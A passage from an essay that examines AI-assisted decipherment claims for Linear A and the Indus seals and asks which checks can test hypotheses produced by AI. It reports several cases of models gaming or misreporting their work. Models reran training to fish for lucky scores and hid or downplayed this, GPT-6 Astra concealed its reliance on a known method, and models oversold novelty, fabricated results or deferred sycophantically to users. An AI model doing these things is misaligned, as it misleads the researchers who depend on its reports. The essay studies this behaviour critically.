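| *na* | *n-w-y* | to dwell (Di Mino's choice) |
| *ra* | *r-w-y* | to drink one's fill |
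| *ka* | *q-w-y* | to hope |
| *sa* | *ṣ-w-y* | to command |
| *a* | *ʾ-w-y* | to desire |

Someone who had started with *ra* could have argued that a worshipper pouring out a drink for a goddess would naturally mention drinking one's fill.

Linear A already has a sign for each of these syllables. The ordinary *na* sign occurs four times in the Iouktas inscription, in three of the words after the verb, so if 301 was also *na*, the scribe wrote one syllable in two ways within a few words. This is possible, since 301 might stand for a variety of *na*. Linear B, for example, has a special sign for *phu* beside the one for *pu*. But Di Mino would need evidence of this from other words that contain 301.

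From this beginning he arrived at readings for 40 signs, including all 13 that AI Clambake counts as peculiar to Linear A, and a lexicon of 408 words with English translations. Kosturdistan, who writes the blog, defended him on the discussion site Hacker News, in *Amateur may have cracked Linear A, a 120-year-old puzzle*, offering as "additional validation" that "his approach produces results". But a wrong reading would produce results too. By the estimate from Pope's counts, a dictionary of 2,000 Semitic roots offers about four candidates for a Linear A word of three syllables, whatever language the word is in. If the matches fall at random, about 99 per cent of such words will have at least one, so the length of the lexicon is no evidence for the reading.

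Di Mino used Claude Code, a tool with which the model writes and runs programs, to build software that searches and cross-references the digitised inscriptions. He could then try an idea on the whole corpus at once, which took much less patience. This helps to discard bad ideas, but it also turns up coincidences just as easily, so readers need to know how many ideas he tried in order to judge the surviving matches.

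Three checks could expose an error in the claim. First, if the language was an ancestor of Hebrew, its sounds should correspond regularly to Hebrew sounds, as Latin *ct* does to Italian *tt* in *noctem* and *notte*, *lactem* and *latte*, *octo* and *otto*. A true lexicon of 408 words should show dozens of such regularities, whereas chance matches would show few. Second, the lexicon should agree with what scholars know of Hebrew's ancestors from the names and words from Canaan that Egyptian and Babylonian scribes recorded in the second millennium BC. Third, those records place the ancestors of Hebrew in the Levant, which makes a Cretan ancestor unlikely, though a related Cretan language is possible.

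Di Mino has also proposed sounds for five unread Linear B signs, and this is the easiest part of his claim to test. Because Linear B records Greek, its specialists could try the five values on the tablets without knowing Semitic languages or accepting his lexicon. The signs are rare, so the test would be small, but the proposal would deserve attention if the values produced known names or Greek words in several places.

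AI Clambake reported in June that Di Mino had a nine-page draft and that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. Neither group appears to have published a verdict. Their agreement to review it shows that they thought it was worth some time, but not that they believed it.

Published comment has been cautious. Jane Adkins (2026) of Dublin City University writes in *Cracking the code* that every ancient language scholars have deciphered needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative, and that Linear A has neither. Di Mino would answer that Hebrew is the relative, but Ventris did not begin by assuming that Linear B was Greek. Adkins thinks AI can do years of cross-referencing in minutes, but in the version of her article on Stuff she warns readers not to confuse finding a pattern with finding the right meaning. That version also carries a correction to its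 description of Di Mino's method.

Barber objected on Language Log that there is too little Linear A text to prove a Semitic reading. The objection still applies because Di Mino has added no Linear A text.

### Accounts that check themselves

Another pair of amateurs, Oliver Woods and Spencer Jemelka, used the same tools on Linear A and claimed far less. In *Deciphering Linear A, one checkable line at a time*, they describe using Claude Code, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex to search the 1,721 inscriptions, write code and generate objections. Woods and Jemelka decide what to claim. They propose no new sound values, no related language and no translated sentences.

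Their best evidence is arithmetic. A tablet from Hagia Triada lists six people with one unit each and closes with KU-RO, "total", and the number 6. On another tablet, subtotals of 31 and 65 plus one carried unit add up to 97, the number after PO-TO-KU-RO, "grand total". Earlier scholars had suggested both meanings. The second tablet is the stronger evidence, because a number unrelated to the entries would rarely match their sum. The carried unit weakens it slightly, because a reader free to include or omit that unit has two chances of a match, 97 or 96.

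The two men also wrote a program to pick out personal names by their position in a list, without assuming a language. They tested it on 17 names that scholars had already linked to later records, and it found 10. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary words the program also labels as names, because a program that labeled every word a name would find all 17.

Five of the names that Woods and Jemelka picked out resemble names in Linear B lists from Knossos. Other researchers had already proposed one of the five, I-TA-JA. Woods and Jemelka say the other four, such as KU-NI-TE, may be new, but that the result depends on how they standardised the spellings and which words they chose to compare. The comparison is reasonable, since the people of Crete did not all change their names when Greek-speaking officials took over the accounts.

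For important claims, they write down what would count as failure before they run the test. One broad theory about the accounts failed such a test, and they dropped it. They looked for Minoan name patterns in 28 names from Cyprus and found none. They also compared a widely used digital transcription of Linear A with an expert's record of the signs, and flagged some words as different or uncertain. In some of these, editors had joined or tidied damaged signs, which made the text look more complete than it is on the clay. Anyone who builds a lexicon by computer, as Di Mino did, needs this kind of check, because the program will match a wrongly transcribed sign to a Hebrew root as readily as a correct one.

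### Old Tamil on the Indus seals

A reading of the Indus script by the data scientist Siva Raj went viral on X. According to National Geographic, it began when Raj and his collaborator asked Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that this was impossible because there was no Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one and asked how.

Raj was right that a decipherer can do without a bilingual text. Ventris had none, but he was working on a syllabary, in which a value for one sign fixed the values of others, so his mistakes showed up. Like Ventris, Raj and his collaborator worked on structure before language, but they assumed that most Indus signs stand for whole words. If so, the reading of a "fish" sign does not constrain the reading of a "jar" sign, and a mistake about one does not show up in the other.

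The researchers assumed that many seals bear names and titles, and found a pattern in the order of the signs: an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude then judged what each sign depicted and translated those words into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a family of languages spoken in eastern and central India. By its assessment, the known personal names fitted the seals best in Old Tamil.

They report deciphering 150 signs, which make up 86 per cent of the legible signs in the corpus, and say they can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. Like the coverage score of the AI-era Voynich glossaries, the 86 per cent depends on how common the 150 signs are, not on what they mean. It also explains much of the two-thirds figure, because the seals have only about five signs each. If 86 per cent of signs are assigned a meaning and the rest are scattered at random, 47 per cent of five-sign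 inscriptions will be completely covered, and 64 per cent of three-sign inscriptions.

Yannis Assael, a Google DeepMind researcher who builds AI tools for ancient texts, had explained in the Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* that neural networks are poorly suited to unread scripts because they need a great deal of data, while a decipherer has to match a few characters to the sounds of an unknown language. Raj did not train a network on the seals. Claude's training on other text allowed it to generate plenty of material about Tamil names and pictures of fish, but the seal inscriptions were still short.

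### Scrambled seals and Japanese names

Raj and his collaborator ran a control in which they scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. They reasoned that if the method could read nothing in the scrambled version, the pattern in the real one was genuine. That reasoning is sound, but the pattern is in the order of the signs, and that order does not identify the language they record.

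Suppose somebody reads an Indus seal as English. The seal shows a crown, a fish, three strokes and a jar, and he decides that seals give a title, a name, a number and a trade, so he reads it as "Lord Fisher the Third, potter". He then scrambles the signs into jar, three strokes, crown, fish, which no longer fits the pattern. After repeating this on a thousand seals, he finds that the real ones fit much better than the scrambled ones, and on that basis he announces that the Indus people spoke English.

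His control passes because the signs on Indus seals have preferred positions. Researchers had known this for decades, and Rajesh Rao was among those who modelled it by computer in 2009. The signs would have preferred positions whether the language were Tamil, Sanskrit or one that has died out, and they could have them even if the seals recorded no language. Raghavendra's invented emblems, which stood for gods and guilds and had no sounds, were also orderly, so scrambling them would have lowered their score too.

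Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran a different control, replacing Tamil with Japanese and leaving the seals and the code unchanged. The same seal could also be "read" in Japanese, and he concluded that "the Indus script has not been cracked". The test exposed the problem because it changed only the language, which Raj claimed to have identified. Almost nobody expects Japanese in the Indus Valley in 2500 BC, although Bando Research Corporation's *Deciphering Indus Script as Japanese* (2021) seriously proposes such a reading. It treats the signs as single syllables, claims that some are shared with Minoan writing, and includes a section on how the inscriptions match the cartoons beside them.

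Raj also tested Sanskrit and Munda, and both did worse than Tamil. This resembles Garlapati's control, and it would have been a good one if the three languages had been tested on equal terms. Garlapati suspected that choosing "picture-friendly" names could rig the comparison. Japanese has many such names. Tanaka means "in the middle of the rice field", Ishikawa "stone river" and Kumagai "bear valley". A classic Sanskrit name such as Devadatta, "given by a god", is harder to draw.

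The number of names on each list also matters. If each name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting a given seal by accident, 86 per cent of seals will match at least one name from a list of 2,000, but only 18 per cent will match one from a list of 200. Old Tamil has a large early literature, while nobody wrote down much of any Munda language before the nineteenth century. So Munda could match far fewer seals than Old Tamil even if the seals were in Munda. The earliest Old Tamil texts are also about 2,000 years younger than the seals, so even if the Indus people spoke a Dravidian language, its names need not have resembled those in the Tamil lists.

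Garlapati's reading of one seal in Japanese proves only that the code can produce a false reading. If the code read two-thirds of the seals in Tamil and a twentieth of them in Japanese, Raj would still have to explain the Japanese readings, and his critics would have to explain why Tamil fit so many more seals. A fair test would use name lists of equal length for a dozen languages, drawn up by people who had not seen the seals, and would publish each language's score on the whole corpus. Other people also reported that the code failed in their tests. Rajesh Rao told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand, "but we do need rigor and peer review".

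### The seeds behind the elliptic curves

Proposed answers to a puzzle in American cryptography, about where certain numbers came from, are much easier to test. Anyone can check an answer immediately, whether it comes from a person or an AI model.

The numbers are the "seeds" of elliptic curves, which underlie many of the digital signatures that prove who sent a message. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard that the United States adopted in 2000. Anyone could calculate the curves from the seeds, but the agency did not explain how it had chosen the seeds. Some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that gave weak curves it could break. According to one employee's recollection, the seeds came from a joke phrase that a standard function had turned into numbers.

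In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the phrase. Anyone can check a proposed phrase by running it through the function and comparing the result with the published number, so a claimant does not have to persuade anyone that the phrase is plausible or explain how they thought of it.

A seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong recipe has a chance of 1 in 2^160, or about 1 in 10^48, of producing it. Even after 10^15 attempts, the odds against an accidental match would be more than 10^33 to one. The match must also be exact, with no allowance for anything like a loose spelling, a missing consonant or an ambiguous picture.

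A better model might have given Raj better readings of the seals, but he would still have had no equivalent of the 160-bit number, which can be used to reject a wrong phrase even when it suits the story. A wrong reading of a seal can still produce a Tamil name, so getting one doesn't confirm the reading.

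## Which of these tests work on hypotheses produced by AI

A reading of the Indus seals has no check like the one for the elliptic-curve seeds, so it needs the safeguards that decipherers developed for one another. Those safeguards are meant for claims by a person who has read part of the literature and tries a few hundred ideas in a lifetime. An AI system may have read nearly everything published about a script and can propose thousands of readings in a day, which weakens some of the safeguards and makes others easier to apply.

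### Text the model has not seen

Tablet Ta 641 was a fair test of Ventris's decipherment of Linear B because it was still in the ground when he settled the sound values of the signs. A language model learns from a large share of the text on the web, so a text is new to the model only if nobody had published it when the developer collected the training data, or if its owner has kept it secret.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that the research group Epoch AI built on this principle. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on the processors used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the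 internet. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's method did not help.

The test was out of date within months, before Epoch had finished writing it up, because newly released models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. It had based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and had searched the code it was given for the name, but it did not mention SDPO in its write-up. A reader who had never heard of SDPO could have taken the result for a discovery.

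Prior knowledge does not always make much difference. Epoch also tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that players have written about for nearly a decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers repeated the test on a sequel released this year. At the hardest level, Astra won 17 per cent of games in the original and 35 per cent in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest level is easier. To correct roughly for this, we can compare Astra with top human players, who win an estimated 85 per cent of games in the original and 95 per cent in the sequel. Their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel, and Astra's are about 2.6 times as high. If Astra had relied mainly on memorised advice about the old game, its odds should have improved much less than the human players' did.

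A model can have memorised other people's guesses about an undeciphered script, even though nobody knows the answer. Asko Parpola proposed decades ago that the fish sign on the Indus seals stands for the Dravidian word *min*, which means both "fish" and "star", and many books and websites repeat the idea. When Claude judged that Old Tamil, a Dravidian language, fitted the seals best, it may have been drawing on those sources. Its agreement with Parpola's school is therefore weak support for either. Deciphered scripts are no better for testing an AI decipherer, since a model can recall, for example, the values that Ventris found for Linear B.

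Newly found texts avoid both problems. An excavator who found a Linear A tablet could announce it but withhold the text until everyone claiming a decipherment had deposited a table of sign values.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used secrecy in this way to test AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

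### When the second reader is a copy of the first

The agreement among the sealed translations of 1857 persuaded the committee because four different men had made them. Agreement among four copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the copies have learned from the same text in the same way.

Statisticians have a formula for how much less. If *n* readers each give a score, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

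n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent readers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent readers, and a million copies are still worth only two.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

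Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If they choose the same wrong answer only by chance when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 75 per cent of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, that figure drops to about 62 per cent. When two models that learned from the same books both read a fish sign as the Tamil word for "fish", the second reading adds very little support to the first.

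Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, which found that greater ability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse. Newbold also favoured his own work, but unlike a model, he could not be copied to produce many reviewers with the same bias.

The problem also affects software. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that people increasingly use AI systems to write code, write its tests, and check it. If a model misunderstands the task while writing both a program and its test, the incorrect program passes.

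The sign values and spelling rules of a decipherment in the strict sense can go into a short program, which gives the same output whoever runs it. Copies of a model can then produce the reading no worse than human readers. The output still needs an independent judge of whether it is good Greek or good Tamil, preferably a person who has not seen the claim.

### Controls that a critic chooses

AI makes negative controls much easier to run. A model that can read one corpus can read fifty invented ones with the same instructions, whereas J. Gilpin Pyle had to count words through *Hamlet* by hand. The number of controls limits how strongly a success can support a claim. If none of 50 control texts gives a reading as good as the real one, we can be 95 per cent confident that the method's rate of false success is below about 6 per cent. A success on the real text can then multiply the odds that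 the claim is true by at least 16, provided that the method reliably succeeds on texts it should be able to read. With 1,000 controls and no false successes, the figure is over 300.

These figures hold only if the controls could have caught the error. No number of scrambled seals could have shown Siva Raj that the language was wrong, and it was a critic, Harsha Garlapati, who thought of trying Japanese. Claimants tend to choose controls that test what they already doubt, while a critic is more likely to test what the claimant takes for granted. With AI tools, the critic can do this in an evening if the claimant has published the code and the exact instructions.

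AI systems may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem no human decipherer posed on this scale. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents they were being tested, partly because it is increasingly hard to hide this from capable models. A model that has seen the Indus corpus in training may recognise genuine seals and treat invented ones as a trick. If it then reads only the genuine ones, the control will appear to support the reading. A tester can make recognition harder by replacing the signs with arbitrary numbers. But Raj's method depended on what the signs depict, so a control for it would need invented pictures in a style the model could not tell from the real one.

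The agents in the NeurIPS experiment ran some good comparisons themselves. One agent's main claim was that its way of steering a model's personality worked better than a rival method. When it gave the rival the same training budget, the advantage disappeared and it dropped the claim. It ran this test late, after earlier reviews had gone badly, but many human decipherers never ran a comparable one.

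Kirgis and colleagues also lacked the opposite control, a text that should have passed. They told each agent to have another copy of the model review its drafts, and the reviewer never accepted one in about fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts also rejected both papers, so the reviewer may have had good judgement. But without testing it on a good paper, they couldn't tell whether it would have rejected everything.

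### Ten thousand tries and one report

Newbold recorded only the arrangements of letters that made Latin, so nobody knows how many he rejected. A claimant who works with an AI system can keep and publish every instruction, program and result. AI therefore allows a complete count of the choices for the first time, but it also makes the count much more necessary.

Owen and Bye's experiment shows why. Both models struggled to improve on the existing method, so they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. The results of such runs differ a little by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Epoch's researchers discovered the reruns in the models' records, which indicate that both models had recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable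 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

Decipherment offers the same temptation. Suppose that a system generates 10,000 complete sets of sign values for Linear A, and that a claimant checks each against a new tablet on which three words stand beside pictures. Suppose also that a wrong set has a 7 per cent chance of producing a suitable word for each picture, which is the earlier estimate for a chance match with KU-RO, "total", in one language family. A wrong set then passes all three tests about once in 2,900 tries:

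0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.00034

On average, three or four of the 10,000 sets would pass by accident, and the chance that at least one would is about 97 per cent. A claimant who publishes only a set that passed appears to have beaten odds of 2,900 to 1, but he would almost certainly have found one even if none of his sets fitted the tablet's language.

Readers can correct for this if they know how many sets he tried. Each further word beside a picture makes an accidental pass about 14 times less likely, so four more words more than offset a search through 10,000 sets. If the tablet had contained seven such words, the chance of even one accidental pass in that search would have been about 1 in 12,000. So few extra words are enough only because the system fixes each set before it is tested on the tablet.

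The count has to include undisclosed failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI developer can submit many machine-written papers to a conference, announce an acceptance and never disclose the rejections. Conference decisions are noisy enough for this to work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 60 of them has a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

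### Fixing the structure before the meaning

Kober put Linear B signs into a grid before anyone had guessed their sounds. Her conclusions later limited which guesses Ventris could make. AI systems are well suited to this kind of work because finding groups and regularities in a corpus doesn't require knowing what the text means.

Miguel Valério, a specialist in ancient inscriptions, and the computational linguist Michele Corazza used a neural network in this way on Cypro-Minoan, the script of Bronze Age Cyprus, which survives in about 200 inscriptions. The Long Now Foundation article describes how they tested whether many of its signs were variants of one another, like *G* and *g*. The network grouped the signs by shape and by the signs around them. Valério then drew up a list of about 60 signs, which he thinks stand for syllables.

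Valério and Corazza checked the method against the related Cypriot syllabary, which scholars can read, and the network was right 70 per cent of the time. People still have to find many mistakes, but they know roughly how many to expect. Valério doubts that any such network will decipher Cypro-Minoan without human direction.

An AI agent left to plan its own research tends to hurry past this stage. One of the agents in the NeurIPS experiment planned to spend between 36 and 48 hours comparing three methods. When the first gave some basic positive results, the agent ignored the others and ended its exploration after five hours. The other agent tested a few ways of detecting a problem from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

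*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more basic error that a model made when Epoch's researchers gave it their own work to do. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Finnur Magnússon made a similar mistake at Runamo, where he read a poem in the cracks before anyone had established what made them.

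Software can enforce the right order of work more reliably than a human decipherer's willpower can. The claimant can fix the list of signs, the reading direction and the word divisions in a dated file, then have a separate run of the model propose meanings without write access to it. A program that applies a fixed table also prevents the claimant from adding a final *s* to a word whenever one is needed, as Faucounau could.

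### How far to trust a model's confidence

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, a field with regular patterns and long practice with feedback, also apply to AI models. Developers train models on very large numbers of mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can grade, but they cannot do the same with unread scripts because nobody knows the answers.

Studies of calibration, which compare how sure a model is with how often it is right, mostly use questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions generally matched its accuracy, but matched it less well after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. Current models may do better. Even so, good calibration on exam questions would not show how far to trust a model that is 90 per cent confident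 in its reading of an Indus seal.

Models can also lean towards whatever the user seems to believe. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that all of them did this in several kinds of task. Developers train assistants on people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. This may have happened in Raj's Indus project, where Claude dropped its first objection after he asked about Linear B, although the seal texts were just as short as before and their language no better known.

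The evidence on how honestly models report their own research is mixed. Owen and Bye found that both write-ups oversold the methods' novelty, describing in detail mechanisms that did little and hardly mentioning the earlier work behind them. They judged that the statements were not directly untrue but left out what mattered most. R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, which acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

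Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, read their agents' records and found no significant cheating of this kind. The agents gave up their initial, more appealing claims for negative results, and reported at the end that their own reviews still recommended rejection. They were less careful with outside praise. One external AI reviewing tool, much more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this as important context in their final reports.

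The experiments used different models and set different goals. Epoch asked for a method that beat a target score, and lucky reruns can raise a score. The NeurIPS agents had to satisfy a reviewer. Pressure to raise the score could explain some of the difference in results, but there were too few runs to be sure. In either case, readers needed the full record of the work to judge whether the model had described it fairly.

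### Who has time to refute it

Specialist review was the weakest safeguard even before AI, because refuting a reading takes longer than inventing one. With an AI system, someone who knows no ancient language can produce a lexicon, a statistical analysis and a fluent paper in a few days, but specialists can't check them any faster than before. Nehrdich wrote that he tested the Sanskrit reading of the Indus script because such claims "keep showing up again and again".

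The time it takes to check results also limits researchers who study AI. Kirgis and colleagues could examine only two papers because grading each one in depth took experts days. Owen and Bye write that an AI system's misleading claims forced researchers to check every result, which reduces the value of having it do the research.

AI systems could do some of the reviewing. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents' own reviews included many of the objections that human experts later made, such as that examples were hand-picked and measures might be circular. But the agents gave these objections no more weight than the many minor complaints they also listed, and responded mostly by adding caveats.

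Suppose an AI reviewer rejected 95 per cent of wrong decipherments and passed 90 per cent of right ones. If specialists received 1,000 readings in a year and one was right, they would have to check only about 51, which would make the work possible. But there would be a one in ten chance that the reviewer had rejected the right one, as Eric Thompson rejected Knorozov's decipherment of Maya writing. Nobody knows the real percentages, and it will be hard to measure how often a reviewer rejects correct decipherments, because there are so few of them and they are all already in the models' training data.

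### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At five seconds per line, the long version would take about twelve working years to read. The short version would take less than three weeks, though understanding it would take longer.

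Lean is a language in which an author writes out every definition and step of a proof. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. The program is the same whoever wrote the proof.

Most of the safeguards for decipherment are unnecessary for proofs that a checker can verify. A false proof is no more likely to pass because the model hid a million failed proofs, read every earlier attempt, or is confident in the result. Errors shared between copies of the model do not matter either, because the checker is not a copy.

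People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A flawless proof can establish something slightly different from the famous conjecture, for example because of an odd definition. Mathematicians have to read the statement, the definitions it relies on and the list of axioms. Only this step still needs specialist review. It takes far less work than reading the proof, and the work doesn't grow with the proof's length.

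Other automatic checks are weaker than this, because a score is reliable only if the test behind it is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A program graded every attempt, but people still had to decide which passes were genuine. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

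Experts can sometimes settle that question quickly. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an AI method called TTT-Discover made a piece of graphics-processor code for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called the result "legit". They could see that it used much the same strategy as the best human solutions but carried it out better.

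### Hypotheses in between

A reasonable objection to this comparison is that most scientific hypotheses are neither theorems nor readings of a dead script. Experiments can test a proposed drug, a new alloy or a theory of how birds navigate, but the results may be slow, noisy or open to dispute. The table sorts several kinds of hypothesis by how soon feedback arrives, with approximate times.

| Hypothesis | Source of feedback | Time to feedback | How a wrong one can pass |
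|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | The checking program | Seconds to hours | The formal statement is not the intended one |
| A faster piece of code | A timed run | Minutes | The program exploits a flaw in the test |
| The missing letters of a Greek inscription | Letters that researchers have hidden on purpose | Minutes | Letters lost to damage may be harder to restore than hidden ones |
| A better way to train a model | Training runs against the old method | Days | Someone reports only the luckiest of many runs |
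| An answer to an open research question | Experts who have worked on it | Days to weeks | Someone submits many papers and reports one acceptance |
| A reading of Linear A or the Indus seals | New inscriptions, above all a bilingual | Years, or never | Free choices fit the reading to the text |

The safeguards are most useful in the middle rows. A Lean proof hardly needs them, and a reading of the Indus seals may be too unconstrained for them to help. They are more useful for a proposed training method, because Epoch could expose false improvements within weeks by comparing methods fairly and reading the models' records. AI systems can also be useful in these middle cases well before they are reliable. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Epoch now partly automates one basic kind of chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces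 an acceptable one on the first try. On Epoch's work tasks as a whole, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Work on damaged Greek inscriptions shows how much a known language helps. The historian Thea Sommerschield and Yannis Assael of Google DeepMind built Ithaca, a model that fills gaps in the texts. According to the Long Now Foundation, it restored missing text with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for experts working alone, and experts who used it reached 72 per cent. Accuracy could be measured because the right letters were known. Ithaca also learned from tens of thousands of inscriptions, many more than exist in any unread script.

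A similar test on an unread script would be easy to run, but its result could easily mislead. A model could learn to fill in hidden signs on Linear A tablets from the order of the other signs, without knowing the language, just as Raj's seals fitted a pattern that had nothing to do with Tamil. A test of a reading has to hide something that depends on what the words mean. Someone could hide the pictures and numerals on the tablets and check whether Di Mino's lexicon of 408 words predicts them better than the same lexicon with its meanings shuffled. Claude has probably seen the tablets in training, so the predictions would have to come from a simple program that uses only the lexicon.
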